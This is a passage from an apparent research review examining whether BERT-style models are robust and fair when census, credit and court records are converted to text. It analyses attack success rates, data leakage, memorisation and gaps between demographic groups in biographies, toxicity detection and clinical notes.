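Filler words alone do not explain BERT's lead. The plain Transformer also received the records as templated text, and FGSM still made 92% of its predictions wrong. Filler may even make text models easier to attack, since it gives an attacker more words to change.

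### How well attacks work on words

In a text, a gradient attack has to replace one whole word with another. The gradient applies to the vectors that represent the words, and it gives an estimate of what replacing word a with word b would do:

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

Here e_a and e_b are the vectors of the two words, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at word a. The estimate is reliable only if the vectors are close together, because the loss may rise and then fall between two distant words. An attack that uses this estimate can choose a harmless swap over a harmful one, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

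BERT's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. FGSM made 27% of BERT's predictions wrong, while RIFair made only 2% wrong. RIFair can also succeed by changing the prediction for the person's counterpart, so most of its successes against BERT must have been unfair outcomes in which the original prediction stayed correct. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to BERT's accuracy under a determined attack.

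An attacker could also use both FGSM and RIFair. If both ran on the same records under the same limits, at least one would succeed against BERT on 26.6% to 49.5% of them. The rate would be lowest if FGSM succeeded wherever RIFair did, and highest if they never succeeded on the same record. AutoInt's combined rate would be at least 57.5%, so BERT would still be more robust. Adding ADF's 8.6% raises BERT's maximum to 58.1%, about level with AutoInt's minimum, but BERT would reach that maximum only if no record failed under more than one attack. BERT is therefore probably still more robust than AutoInt against the three attacks combined.

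A stronger attack could still close the gap. On the credit data, the attack by Kazoom and colleagues succeeded against a decision tree three times as often as an earlier attack had. The success rates they list for earlier attacks on neural networks range from 61% to 97%. The networks were trained separately, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole difference, but such a wide range makes any single success rate hard to trust.

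Discrete words are probably not the full explanation, because FGSM and RIFair both succeeded more than 90% of the time against the plain Transformer, whose input was also made of words. The attacks may work on text in general but poorly on BERT, whose deeper network or fragmented words could make the gradient less useful. Researchers could test this by giving BERT the altered texts that fooled the plain Transformer. If many also fooled BERT, the direct attacks on BERT had missed harmful changes, as they did with TabPFN in Scholten's thesis.

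### Whether the original label still applies

In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues formally assume that edits leave the correct answer unchanged, but their earlier example of the 16-year-old girl breaks this assumption. Her record lists "Grade degree" as her schooling and an unknown word as her age, so the label "not employed" may be wrong for the person it describes. The model's two probabilities of employment are both near one half, which is reasonable for such a person, but the experiment counts them as a failure.

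Invalid edits raise the failure rate of any model that uses the facts correctly. This includes tabular models, because the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can produce impossible rows. The comparison overstates BERT's lead if the rules for changing words were stricter than the rules for changing columns, and understates it if they were looser.

The rules for accepting substitutes can also change the gap between two models. On the Adult data, when Li and colleagues accepted substitutes by cosine similarity, BERT's joint resistance rate was 8.9 points higher than DeBERTa-v3's. With the entailment filter, the lead shrank to 1.3 points. Most of BERT's advantage over DeBERTa-v3 depended on edits that the stricter filter rejected. Its advantage over tabular models could shrink in the same way, but the 2026 version did not include those models.

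Human readers could check a sample of the altered records and judge whether the original label is still plausible. Researchers could also allow only small changes to real values, such as 41 working hours instead of 40, which are very unlikely to alter the correct answer.

Invalid edits probably do not explain the whole ranking. BERT and the plain Transformer both received text, but RIFair succeeded about four times as often against the Transformer as against BERT. If RIFair used the same substitutes against both, invalid ones alone would not produce that gap.

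### Answers in the input

Leakage occurs when a model has access to information it should not have, such as the answer. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of machine learning papers. Two of the four datasets in the ranking may have leakage.

The COMPAS template has a slot for whether the person reoffended. If reoffending is the label, the input contains the answer. If the label is instead the COMPAS tool's risk rating, the slot still contains information that a court would not yet have when deciding whether to release someone.

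The Bank Marketing template includes the length of the telephone call, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists in seconds among the inputs. A call of zero seconds always means that the client did not take out a deposit. The bank cannot know the length before it calls, so a model that uses it is no help in deciding whom to call. *Bank marketing dataset*, a data-loading tool, leaves the column out by default because it could cause leakage.

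Leakage can make a model look very robust or very fragile. A model that relies entirely on the reoffending slot will withstand any change to the defendant's age or criminal record, but a single edit to that slot can reverse its prediction. A table usually stores the same fact as a column containing 0 or 1. An attack with a budget of 0.05 can only move a 1 to 0.95, which may not be enough to change the prediction. The comparison would be most misleading if only the text models received these columns, because BERT's lead might then come from the extra information.

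The published rates give some evidence against leakage as the main cause. If the plain Transformer's 94.1% is an average over the four datasets, RIFair must have succeeded against at least 76% of its COMPAS predictions, so the reoffending slot did not protect that model. If leakage had reduced BERT's failure rate to zero on COMPAS and Bank Marketing, its average of 22.9% would imply a rate of 45.8% on the other two datasets, still below AutoInt's overall 57.5%. This argument is weaker, because AutoInt's rate on those two datasets may have been lower than its average.

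The study's code should show which label the models predicted and which columns each received. Researchers could then remove the two suspect columns, retrain all the models and see whether the ranking changes.

### A model that always gives the same answer

*Perturbation Effects* does not report each model's accuracy before the attacks, only a single figure of 84.4% for an unnamed model. A low attack success rate means little without these accuracies, because a useless model that gives every input the same label would have a rate of zero.

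The simplest example is a model that predicts "at most $50,000" for every record in the Adult data. According to *The Adult dataset*, from the University of Toronto's Delve collection, this label is correct for 76.07% of the records, or 75.22% after removing those with missing values. No attack can change the model's predictions, and its selection, false positive and false negative rates are the same for every group, but it misses all of the roughly 11,700 high earners. Its accuracy would still be higher for women, at about 89% compared with 76% overall, because a smaller share of women earn more than $50,000.

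This model would have ranked first if Li and colleagues attacked only the records that each model had classified correctly. They probably did, because BERT almost certainly misclassifies more than 2% of the unaltered records, so its 2% error rate under RIFair cannot include those mistakes. A model that predicts high income only in a few obvious cases would gain some of the same advantage.

BERT did not give every example the same label on all four datasets, because the FGSM attack changed more than a quarter of its predictions. It may have come close to doing so on one of them, most likely Bank Marketing, where always predicting "no" is right about 88% of the time.

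Readers also need a model's clean accuracy to judge whether it is useful under attack. Suppose BERT was the model with 84.4% accuracy and that this figure was for Adult. If FGSM succeeded against 26.6% of its correct predictions, its robust accuracy would be 0.844 × 0.734, or about 62%. That is 14 points lower than the accuracy of always predicting a low income.

Language models sometimes classify tabular data no better than a baseline that always chooses the most common class. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) retested TabuLa-8B, a generative model trained on millions of tables, on 165 datasets. It did no better than this baseline on 65 of them, and its median gain over the baseline on two-class tasks was 2.5 percentage points. Gorla and Puduppully also surveyed five papers on such models and found that none reported this baseline.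 TabuLa-8B was given only four examples for each task, so a BERT model fine-tuned on thousands of records should be less prone to this problem.

They recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model agrees with the true labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the model's accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected if predictions and labels were unrelated but each class kept its frequency in both. Two models with similar accuracy can have different kappas. A constant model has a kappa of zero, as did TabuLa-8B on a stroke dataset, despite an accuracy of 94.9%. On a dataset of space missions, TabuLa-8B's accuracy was only 0.1 points above the baseline, but its kappa was 0.24 because it identified some of the rarer cases.

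### Missing rivals and controls

Li and colleagues did not test boosted trees or random forests, which are among the strongest models for tables. Their ranking therefore supports the claim that BERT is more robust than some neural networks, but not than tabular models in general. Trees would not necessarily have been more robust than BERT. Djilani and colleagues found no consistent advantage for trees over neural networks, and Kazoom and colleagues found that the attack they tested succeeded almost equally often against trees and fine-tuned RoBERTa.

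In the loan test by Djilani and colleagues, RLN was the weakest model under attack and STG the strongest, so a ranking that also includes fragile networks like RLN but no robust one like STG would make BERT look better. Poorly tuned competing models would have the same effect. Researchers should give every model the same number of tuning trials and choose the settings without looking at the attack results.

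Random variation is unlikely to explain the 23.6-point gap between BERT and AutoInt under FGSM. If Li and colleagues had attacked 1,000 records per model, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. That figure reflects only the choice of records, and robustness can also vary between training runs. Repeated runs could reorder models that are a few points apart, but they would probably not erase BERT's lead.

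Size and tokenisation matter most in the comparison with the plain Transformer. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, whereas a Transformer with a fixed list of whole words would replace them all with the same unknown-word marker. If an attacker changed "USA" to a synonym missing from that list, the plain Transformer would lose the country, while BERT could still use the pieces. The plain Transformer's high failure rate might then be due to its vocabulary, which would weaken the evidence that pretraining protects BERT and that the attacks work well on text.

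Gorla and Puduppully show how to separate such causes. To test whether training on tables had improved TabuLa-8B, they trained a copy of its base model, Llama-3-8B, on general instructions that contained no tables. Across 119 classification datasets, average accuracy was 47.7% for the base model, 58.6% for the copy and 63.5% for TabuLa-8B. Training on general instructions alone therefore produced about 69% of the improvement. The ranking lacked the equivalent control for BERT, which is a randomly initialised copy.

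### Memorised benchmarks

A language model whose pretraining data included the test records may have memorized their labels. This is mainly a concern for generative models, which are trained on huge collections of web pages where copies of public datasets are common.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, used four tests to find out which tables GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised:

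- The header test gives the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one highly distinctive value in a row and asks for it.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

Both models could continue the first rows of Adult, perhaps because those rows often appear in online tutorials and notebooks. The tests found no evidence that the models had memorised other rows of Adult, or any of ACS Income, its modern replacement, which Bordt and colleagues took from the 2022 survey. A model can pass these tests only if it has seen the data, but a model that fails them may still have seen it.

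Memorisation can make a model look both more accurate and more fragile. When Bordt and colleagues slightly changed the numbers or reformatted the data, accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points on memorised datasets but did not fall on new ones. In a robustness test on a memorised dataset, that loss would be counted as a weakness, although part of the original accuracy had come from recall.

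Memorisation is probably not the main reason for good results on Adult. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), attributes GPT-4's 98% accuracy on Titanic to memorisation, but its good performance on Adult to having learned how the columns relate to one another. GPT-4 may still have learned these relationships from the dataset, but they are more useful for new records than memorised answers.

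Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, developed a more sensitive test. A model must choose the correct values for hidden columns from five options, or pick the real row out of five similar ones. Silvestri and colleagues count a dataset as contaminated if the model does significantly better than random guessing. By this standard, all six models in their published list, with 7 to 70 billion weights, were contaminated with Adult, but none was contaminated with any of four other public datasets, including one on diabetes.

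This standard is low for census data because general knowledge also helps a model meet it. A model that has never seen the Adult dataset could guess that someone listed as a "husband" is male. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much contamination raises accuracy, so their result is a reason for caution but cannot be used to correct a score.

The clearest case is TabuLa-8B, which was 99.6% accurate at predicting whether women were in the labour force. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 test records, with the answers, in its training data. Some columns had different names, so a search for exact copies could have missed the records.

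BERT is much less likely to have memorised these datasets, because Devlin and colleagues pretrained it on books and Wikipedia, leaving out Wikipedia's tables and lists. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were also trained on web pages, so some exposure is possible. Researchers could check for it before fine-tuning by hiding values in real records, having the encoder predict them, and repeating the test on records from a newer survey. If the encoder did much better on the old records, they were probably in its pretraining data. Using only survey data collected after the model's training would avoid the problem.

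### A matched test

A fair test would alter the table row before converting it to text, so that every model is tested on the same changed facts, whether its input is columns or sentences. Kazoom and colleagues came close to this by using one attack method on trees, TabPFN and RoBERTa and reporting accuracy before the attack, but they did not report how large the changes were.

1. **Choose the data.** Use recent survey records and remove any column that would be unknown when someone makes the decision. Give every model the same remaining columns and the same training and test records.
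2. **Choose the models.** Include BERT, BERT's network trained from random weights, boosted trees, a random forest and several neural networks for tables. Tune them all equally and train each at least five times.
3. **List the permitted edits.** For each record, decide which facts can change and to what values. A clerk might type 41 hours instead of 40, but "Grade degree" is not a valid entry. People should check that the original label remains plausible.
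4. **Alter the rows and convert them.** Tabular models receive the altered row directly. Text models receive the same row through a fixed template that the attacker cannot change.
5. **Attack every model in several ways.** Use a search that needs only the model's outputs, and add gradient attacks where they work. Then try every altered row that fooled one model on all the others.
6. **Report the results together.** Give each model's accuracy before and after the attack, its attack success rate, its kappa and the score of a constant model. Show the results for each dataset and demographic group, and the variation between training runs.

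For small budgets, the researchers could test every permitted change. Suppose each of 16 facts has four permitted alternatives and the attacker may change one or two facts. The number of altered rows is

16 × 4 + 120 × 4² = 1,984,

where 120 is the number of ways to choose two facts out of 16. For 1,000 people, that makes about two million predictions per model, which is practical even for BERT. No attack within the budget could then find a failure that this search had missed, so differences in attack strength would disappear. With three changes the number rises to 37,824 per person, and a search would be more practical.

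The main result for each model f would be its robust accuracy:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in P(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, yᵢ is person i's true label and P(xᵢ) contains the original row and all its permitted variants. The bracket is 1 if every prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. To test robust individual fairness as well, the researchers would add versions of each row with every other value of the sensitive attributes.

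Researchers should test changes of wording separately, because these affect only text models. One experiment could keep the facts fixed and replace the template's words with synonyms or reorder its sentences. The result may matter little to a bank that controls its own template, but it matters if applicants write their own descriptions.

If BERT outperformed the tabular models in this test but its randomly initialised copy did not, pretraining would be the most likely reason. If both outperformed them, the cause would more likely be the network or the text format. If BERT's lead disappeared, the earlier ranking was probably due more to how the attacks changed words and columns, or to which models were compared with BERT.

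## Gaps between groups when BERT-style models read ordinary text

BERT-style models make more mistakes about some groups than about others, even when nobody has tampered with the input. Researchers have measured these gaps on biographies, online comments and hospital notes. Most of the measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and cover BERT, RoBERTa and the first DeBERTa, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for newer encoders such as ModernBERT. The 2026 version of Xuran Li's study tested DeBERTa-v3 on biographies and comments, but it counted unfair pairs under attack rather than measuring gaps in error rates.

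### Biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier, all simpler than BERT, when they released Bias in Bios. One, whose only input was the set of words in each biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified.

The classifiers tended to recognise people of the minority gender in an occupation less often than people of the majority gender. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap in true positive rates between women and men was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

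RoBERTa shows the same pattern. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned it with ten random seeds on each of several versions of the training biographies. They report the sum of the gaps over all 28 occupations, ignoring which gender each gap favours, so the averages below are that sum divided by 28.

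| Training biographies | Average gap | Correlation with share of women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.5 points | 0.76 | 86.1% |
| First names and gendered words removed | 7.2 points | 0.70 | 85.1% |
| Men and women equalised in each occupation by dropping biographies | 5.7 points | 0.32 | 86.1% |

Chance inflates these averages, because a random difference in either direction counts as a gap. The least common occupation, rapper, has only about 350 test biographies before balancing by gender. The correlations are better evidence of a real pattern, since random errors would not vary with the share of women.

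### What removing names and pronouns does

Deleting names and gendered words from the training data narrowed RoBERTa's average gap by only 1.3 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found much the same with older classifiers, where the correlation between the gap and gender balance fell to 0.71–0.74.

Biographies contain many other clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from biographies without names or pronouns, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. It was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were the strongest clues, and their occupation classifier gave "women" more weight once the pronouns were removed. Men and women may also describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same profession, and deleting a list of words cannot remove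 those differences.

It also matters whether the words are deleted from the test data as well as the training data. Orgad and colleagues describe removing them only from the training data, so their test biographies may still have included pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a network trained without pronouns gave more attention to "she" when the word appeared later, probably because its word vectors already linked "she" to other gendered words. An employer who removes pronouns from training data should therefore remove them from applications too.

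Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used only biographies without pronouns, but RoBERTa was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. The simple word-based classifier, whose input included pronouns, had the same ratio, recognising 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones.

Swapping the gendered words instead of deleting them tests individual fairness. When De-Arteaga and colleagues made the swap, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. The recurrent network's predictions changed least often, yet its gaps still followed gender balance closely (a correlation of 0.82).

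### Comments that mention identity groups

Toxicity detection can wrongly remove harmless comments (false positives) or leave abusive ones online (false negatives). In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 pretrained models for this task, 13 of them encoders. They used the Jigsaw comments and HateXplain, a smaller set of posts from Twitter and a similar site.

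For each topic, they compared comments that mention it with comments that do not. They took the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates, and reported the larger of the two. These are the results for BERT on Jigsaw:

| Comments that mention | Gap |
|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 |
| Muslims | 0.20 |
| Christians | 0.10 |
| Jews | 0.06 |
| Any race | 0.10 |
| Black people | 0.13 |
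| White people | 0.12 |
| Any gender | 0.10 |
| Men | 0.13 |
| Women | 0.12 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 |

A gap of 0.20 means that one of BERT's two rates differs by 20 percentage points between comments that mention Muslims and comments that do not. The gap doesn't show which rate differs or in which direction. BERT might wrongly flag harmless comments about Muslims, or it might miss abuse aimed at them, and a moderator would need to know which to fix the problem.

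Performance on the smaller groups is also hard to measure. Baldini and colleagues included every group with at least 100 test comments. If 20 of 100 comments are toxic and the model catches 70% of them, the standard error of that rate is about ten points. Taking the larger of two absolute differences pushes the result up further, so even a model that performed equally well on every group would show some gap.

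About 40% of the test comments that mention men also mention women. Because the two groups share these comments, the near-equal figures for men and women do not show that BERT treats the two alike.

### Model, size and random seed

Models with similar accuracy can have very different gaps between groups. The fairest and least fair of the 14 models differed in fairness by about 0.10 on Jigsaw and 0.15 on HateXplain, while their accuracy differed much less.

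The random seed, which sets the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples, can affect the gap between groups as much as the choice of model does. On HateXplain, DeBERTa-large's gap for comments about religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A developer who trained it once could have ended up with one of the smallest gaps in the comparison or one of the largest, and accuracy would not have shown which. On Jigsaw, which has far more training data, the seed changed the gap by up to 0.05.

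Larger models had slightly smaller gaps between groups. The correlation between size and gap was −0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain, so size accounts for about 13% and 4% of the variation. For religion, DistilBERT, one of the smallest models, offered the best combination of accuracy and fairness on HateXplain, and ELECTRA-large, one of the largest, did so on Jigsaw. The models also differ in design and pretraining text, so even these weak correlations may not be due to size.

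On Jigsaw, the gap for religion generally kept shrinking with more training data, even after accuracy had levelled off. On HateXplain, the gap rose and fell with no clear trend. Baldini and colleagues also shrank many of the gaps by adjusting a trained model's outputs.

Given these results, a difference of 0.05 in fairness between two encoders that were each trained once could be due entirely to the random seed.

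### BERT against a simpler network

BERT showed no clear advantage over a small convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, in a direct comparison. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained both models on the same two tasks. They added up the distances between each group's rate and the overall rate.

| Summed gaps | Convolutional network | BERT |
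|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, false positive rate | 0.197 | 0.290 |
| Jigsaw, true positive rate | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| Bias in Bios, true positive rate | 0.131 | 0.148 |

On Jigsaw, BERT's false alarms were spread less evenly across the groups, but its detection of real toxicity was more even. The difference on Bias in Bios is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

This BERT may also have been poorly trained. On Jigsaw, it scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one with probability 0.914, compared with 0.957 for the simpler network. Another BERT in the same study, trained to withstand word swaps, reached 0.968. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that BERT is less fair, but it doesn't support the claim that pretraining on text makes a classifier fairer.

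### Clinical notes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, looked for gaps in predictions about hospital patients. They further pretrained SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, on about two million notes from the MIMIC-III database, which covers intensive care at one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. They then trained classifiers for 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to detect 28 conditions or groups of conditions, once from all of a patient's notes and once from a single early note.

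For each task, they compared patients by gender, language, ethnicity and insurance type. They measured differences in how often the classifier predicted the condition, how often it detected real cases, and how often it correctly ruled the condition out. They found statistically significant gaps for all four attributes, often in favour of the majority group. White patients made up about 81% of the data and English speakers about 84%, so the classifiers had far fewer examples from other groups.

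Comparing two groups on 57 tasks with three measures takes 171 tests, and about nine gaps would look significant at the 5% level even if the model treated the groups identically. Some gaps may also be medically correct, since the model should predict a disease more often in a group where it is more common. Gaps in the share of real cases caught are more worrying, although the condition labels come from billing codes and would miss any patient whom doctors failed to diagnose.

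Zhang and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a separate network on its output, each patient's age and three scores for the severity of illness. Any of these inputs could contribute to a gap, so the gaps cannot be attributed to BERT alone. Full fine-tuning might also have changed the result.

*Hurtful Words* also includes an example of bias in the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues gave SciBERT a note about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and had it fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as "white" or "caucasian" and "prison" when the patient was described as "black" or "african american". The evidence is mixed on whether a model with this kind of bias also makes unfair predictions after fine-tuning.

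### Does bias inside the model predict unfair decisions?

Researchers often measure internal bias by the positions of word vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test compares how close a word w lies to two sets of words, A and B:

s(w, A, B) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

If A contains male words and B female ones, a positive score for "career" means its vector is closer to the male words. The full test combines these scores across lists of words.

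Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether these scores predict unfair behaviour. They made sets of word vectors more or less biased, used each set in a working system, and measured its errors by group. Over hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. But they used older word vectors, which stay the same in every sentence, while BERT's change with context.

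*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared two measures of bias across 19 pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa. One was a version of the association test for context-dependent vectors, and the other was the difference between groups in each model's false positive rates on Jigsaw. The correlation between them was −0.12 for gender, −0.06 for race and 0.28 for religion. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

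Part of the problem was that the association test used pleasant and unpleasant words while the task was about toxicity. When Cao and colleagues switched to toxic and non-toxic words, all three correlations rose as expected, to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.42, but they remained too weak to replace a test of the finished classifier.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

A correlation across different models cannot show what causes the gaps, so Steed and colleagues altered a single model. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, they changed its internal bias by adding random noise to its word vectors or by removing the direction associated with gender. These changes had little effect on the gaps they then measured on biographies.

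They also trained RoBERTa's network from random weights, a control missing from the robustness ranking of BERT. Accuracy on biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the disparities stayed in nearly the same occupations, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two models' disparities. The model without pretraining learned them from the fine-tuning biographies alone.

A regression supports this. In simplified form, Steed and colleagues estimated

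log(TPR_she / TPR_he) = β₀ + β₁ · U + β₂ · π + other terms,

where U is the pretrained model's tendency to link an occupation with "she" and π is the share of women among that occupation's training biographies. A ten-point rise in π went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. Lowering U by 0.3, as much as their debiasing did for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%.

The share of women is a stand-in for everything that differs between men's and women's biographies, so β₂ does not predict what would happen if a developer changed the share. Steed and colleagues balanced men and women within each occupation, and RoBERTa's gaps hardly changed. When Orgad and colleagues did the same, the average gap fell from 8.5 to 5.7 points. Pronouns may explain the difference. Steed and colleagues had already deleted them, but Orgad and colleagues left them in, so in unbalanced data "she" was a clue that someone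 was a nurse, and balancing removed that clue.

Pretraining had a clearer effect on toxicity classification. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Pretrained RoBERTa kept almost the same pattern of false alarms and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The pattern disappeared in a network trained from random weights. RoBERTa had probably picked up the association from web text in which people use the word as an insult. The network without pretraining was a poor classifier, with 67.4% accuracy against RoBERTa's 94.3%, but the result still shows that clean fine-tuning data does not reliably erase what a model learned earlier.

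### Why the answer depends on the measure

Orgad and colleagues defend internal measures, but they tested models after fine-tuning and used a different kind of measure. Instead of comparing word positions, they measured how easily a simple classifier could extract a person's gender from the model's internal summary of a biography. At first, this measure explained only 5% of the differences among RoBERTa models in the summed gap.

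Then they froze each model and retrained only its final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The average gap rose from 5.7 points back up to 7.7 for the model trained on balanced data, but stayed at about 7 for the one trained without gendered words. Gender was much easier to extract from the first model than from the second, and after retraining, this internal measure explained 45% of the variation. For DeBERTa the figure rose from zero to 20%. An internal measure can therefore help predict that a gap may return when someone reuses a model, even if it is a poor guide to the model's current decisions.

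This relationship depends on the task and on the text used to measure internal bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation tests with internal bias measured on sentences from a different dataset, and the relationship disappeared, with 2.5% of the variation explained. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran the experiment of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with matching word lists. It found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech.

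*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many internal measures are also incompatible with one another, even when only the sentence template changes, and recommends testing the finished classifier as well. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still lists both problems. Anyone who wants to know whether a classifier treats groups differently should measure its decisions on the task it will perform.

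Internal bias could matter more in a prompted generative model, which has no training on the task to override its earlier associations.

### Testing a classifier from outside

People outside a company can test its classifier by changing a demographic word and comparing the outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *fairBERTs*, did this with a widely used public BERT toxicity model from Hugging Face. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in one sentence cut the predicted probability of toxicity to about a quarter.

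One sentence proves that the model can react to the named religion, but it doesn't show how often the model reacts or whether the reaction matters. If the decision threshold is 0.5, a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 would reverse the decision, but a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 would not.

Repeating the swap over many texts gives a rate. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, define a "fairscore" as

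F = (number of texts whose prediction changes) / (number of texts tested),

so that, despite the name, a lower score is better. They trained a language model to do the rewriting, because changing one word often requires changing others. It can also change the facts. In one of their examples, a child who would be "eleven years old in march" became twenty, and "boys my age" became "men my age".

The same approach works for software that ranks job applicants. A tester can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, as researchers have long done with human employers. If the rankings differ consistently, the name affects them. But the tester cannot tell from this whether qualified women are rejected more often than qualified men, because that requires a representative set of applicants and a reliable record of who was qualified. Swapping names also misses the effect of other clues to gender,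 such as a women's college or a career break.

A tester also cannot easily find the cause of a commercial service's results, because the service may combine a language model with word lists, fixed rules and human review, and the company can change any of them without notice. A tester can attribute a result to a BERT-style encoder only with access to the model itself, as with the one on Hugging Face.

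### Why table rows may differ

A table row usually states the sensitive attribute in the same place in every record, as in "The sex is female", so the model doesn't have to infer it from pronouns or mentions of a husband. This could make the attribute easier to use and easier to remove, although other columns may still reveal it. When one template produces every sentence, differences in writing style between men and women also can't cause gaps, as they do in biographies.

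The toxicity results are even further removed from results on tabular data. As Baldini and colleagues point out, a table row describes one person with one recorded identity, whereas their groups depend on what a comment mentions. BERT's gap of 0.20 for comments about Muslims therefore does not measure how it treats Muslims themselves. The comparison group can also differ. For religion as a whole, it is the comments that mention no religion, whereas everyone in census data has a recorded sex and race.

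Pretraining might also have a different effect on the census task, because "gay" is a common insult online but "The race is Black" is rarely used as one, so the sentence may not trigger the same associations. If the result for biographies carries over, the labels in the census data would affect the gaps more than the pretraining text would. Steed and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that their findings may not generalise to other tasks.

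## Gaps between groups when table rows become sentences

When a language model classifies census or court records from a prompt alone, its gaps between groups are usually larger than those of tabular models trained on the same data. Fine-tuning often reduces the gaps to the level of the tabular models. Almost all of this evidence comes from generative models, and no published study appears to have measured these gaps for a fine-tuned BERT-style model.

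A gap between groups can come from the data, if the labels show the outcome as more common in one group. It can also come from the way the prompt presents the record, or from pretraining, if the model has learned to associate words such as "female" with low pay.

### GPT-3.5 against two tabular models

Liu and colleagues turned records from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit into lists of column names and values, such as "hours per week: 40" and "sex: Female", and gave them to GPT-3.5 with a short task description. They also trained a random forest and a neural network with three hidden layers on the same data, and ran each experiment five times.

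On Adult, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 46.4% of the men and 6.5% of the women. It correctly classified 84.0% of the men who earned more than $50,000 but only 35.7% of the women who did. The gap in true positive rates was 48 percentage points, compared with 12 for the neural network.

The next table shows the COMPAS results. The favourable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend, and the gaps are between Black defendants and everyone else.

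| Model | Gap in selection rate | Gap in true positive rate | Accuracy, Black defendants | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.423 | 0.334 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 0.252 | 0.214 | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.193 | 0.148 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Random forest | 0.271 | 0.199 | 66.2% | 67.1% |
| Neural network | 0.280 | 0.201 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

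All five models favoured defendants who were not Black. The records also included the COMPAS tool's own risk rating, which ProPublica found to be harsher on Black defendants who did not reoffend, so part of each model's gap could have come from that rating.

On German Credit, GPT-3.5 had almost no gap because it classified 98% of applicants as good risks. Its accuracy was 47% for women and 56% for men, about the same as random guessing.

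### How much comes from base rates

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate p, the share of its members who belong in the favourable class, and on the model's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

A perfect model has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so it selects exactly the share p of each group. The base rates in the test data follow from the figures that Liu and colleagues report:

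p = (accuracy + selection rate − 1) / (2 × TPR − 1)

For men on Adult, this gives (0.742 + 0.464 − 1) / (2 × 0.840 − 1), or about 30%. For women it gives about 13%.

Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with those base rates, a perfect model selects 130 women and 300 men, so its demographic parity gap is 0.17. Selecting 300 women would close the gap, but the model would misclassify 170 of them and its overall accuracy would fall from 100% to 91.5%.

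GPT-3.5's gap without examples was 0.399, more than twice as large. By the same equations, its false positive rate was about 2% for women and 30% for men, so it often predicted a high income for low-earning men but rarely for low-earning women. If women had been as likely as men to have a high income and GPT-3.5's error rates had stayed the same, it would have predicted a high income for about 12% of women. The gap would still have been 0.34, so most of it came from unequal error rates.

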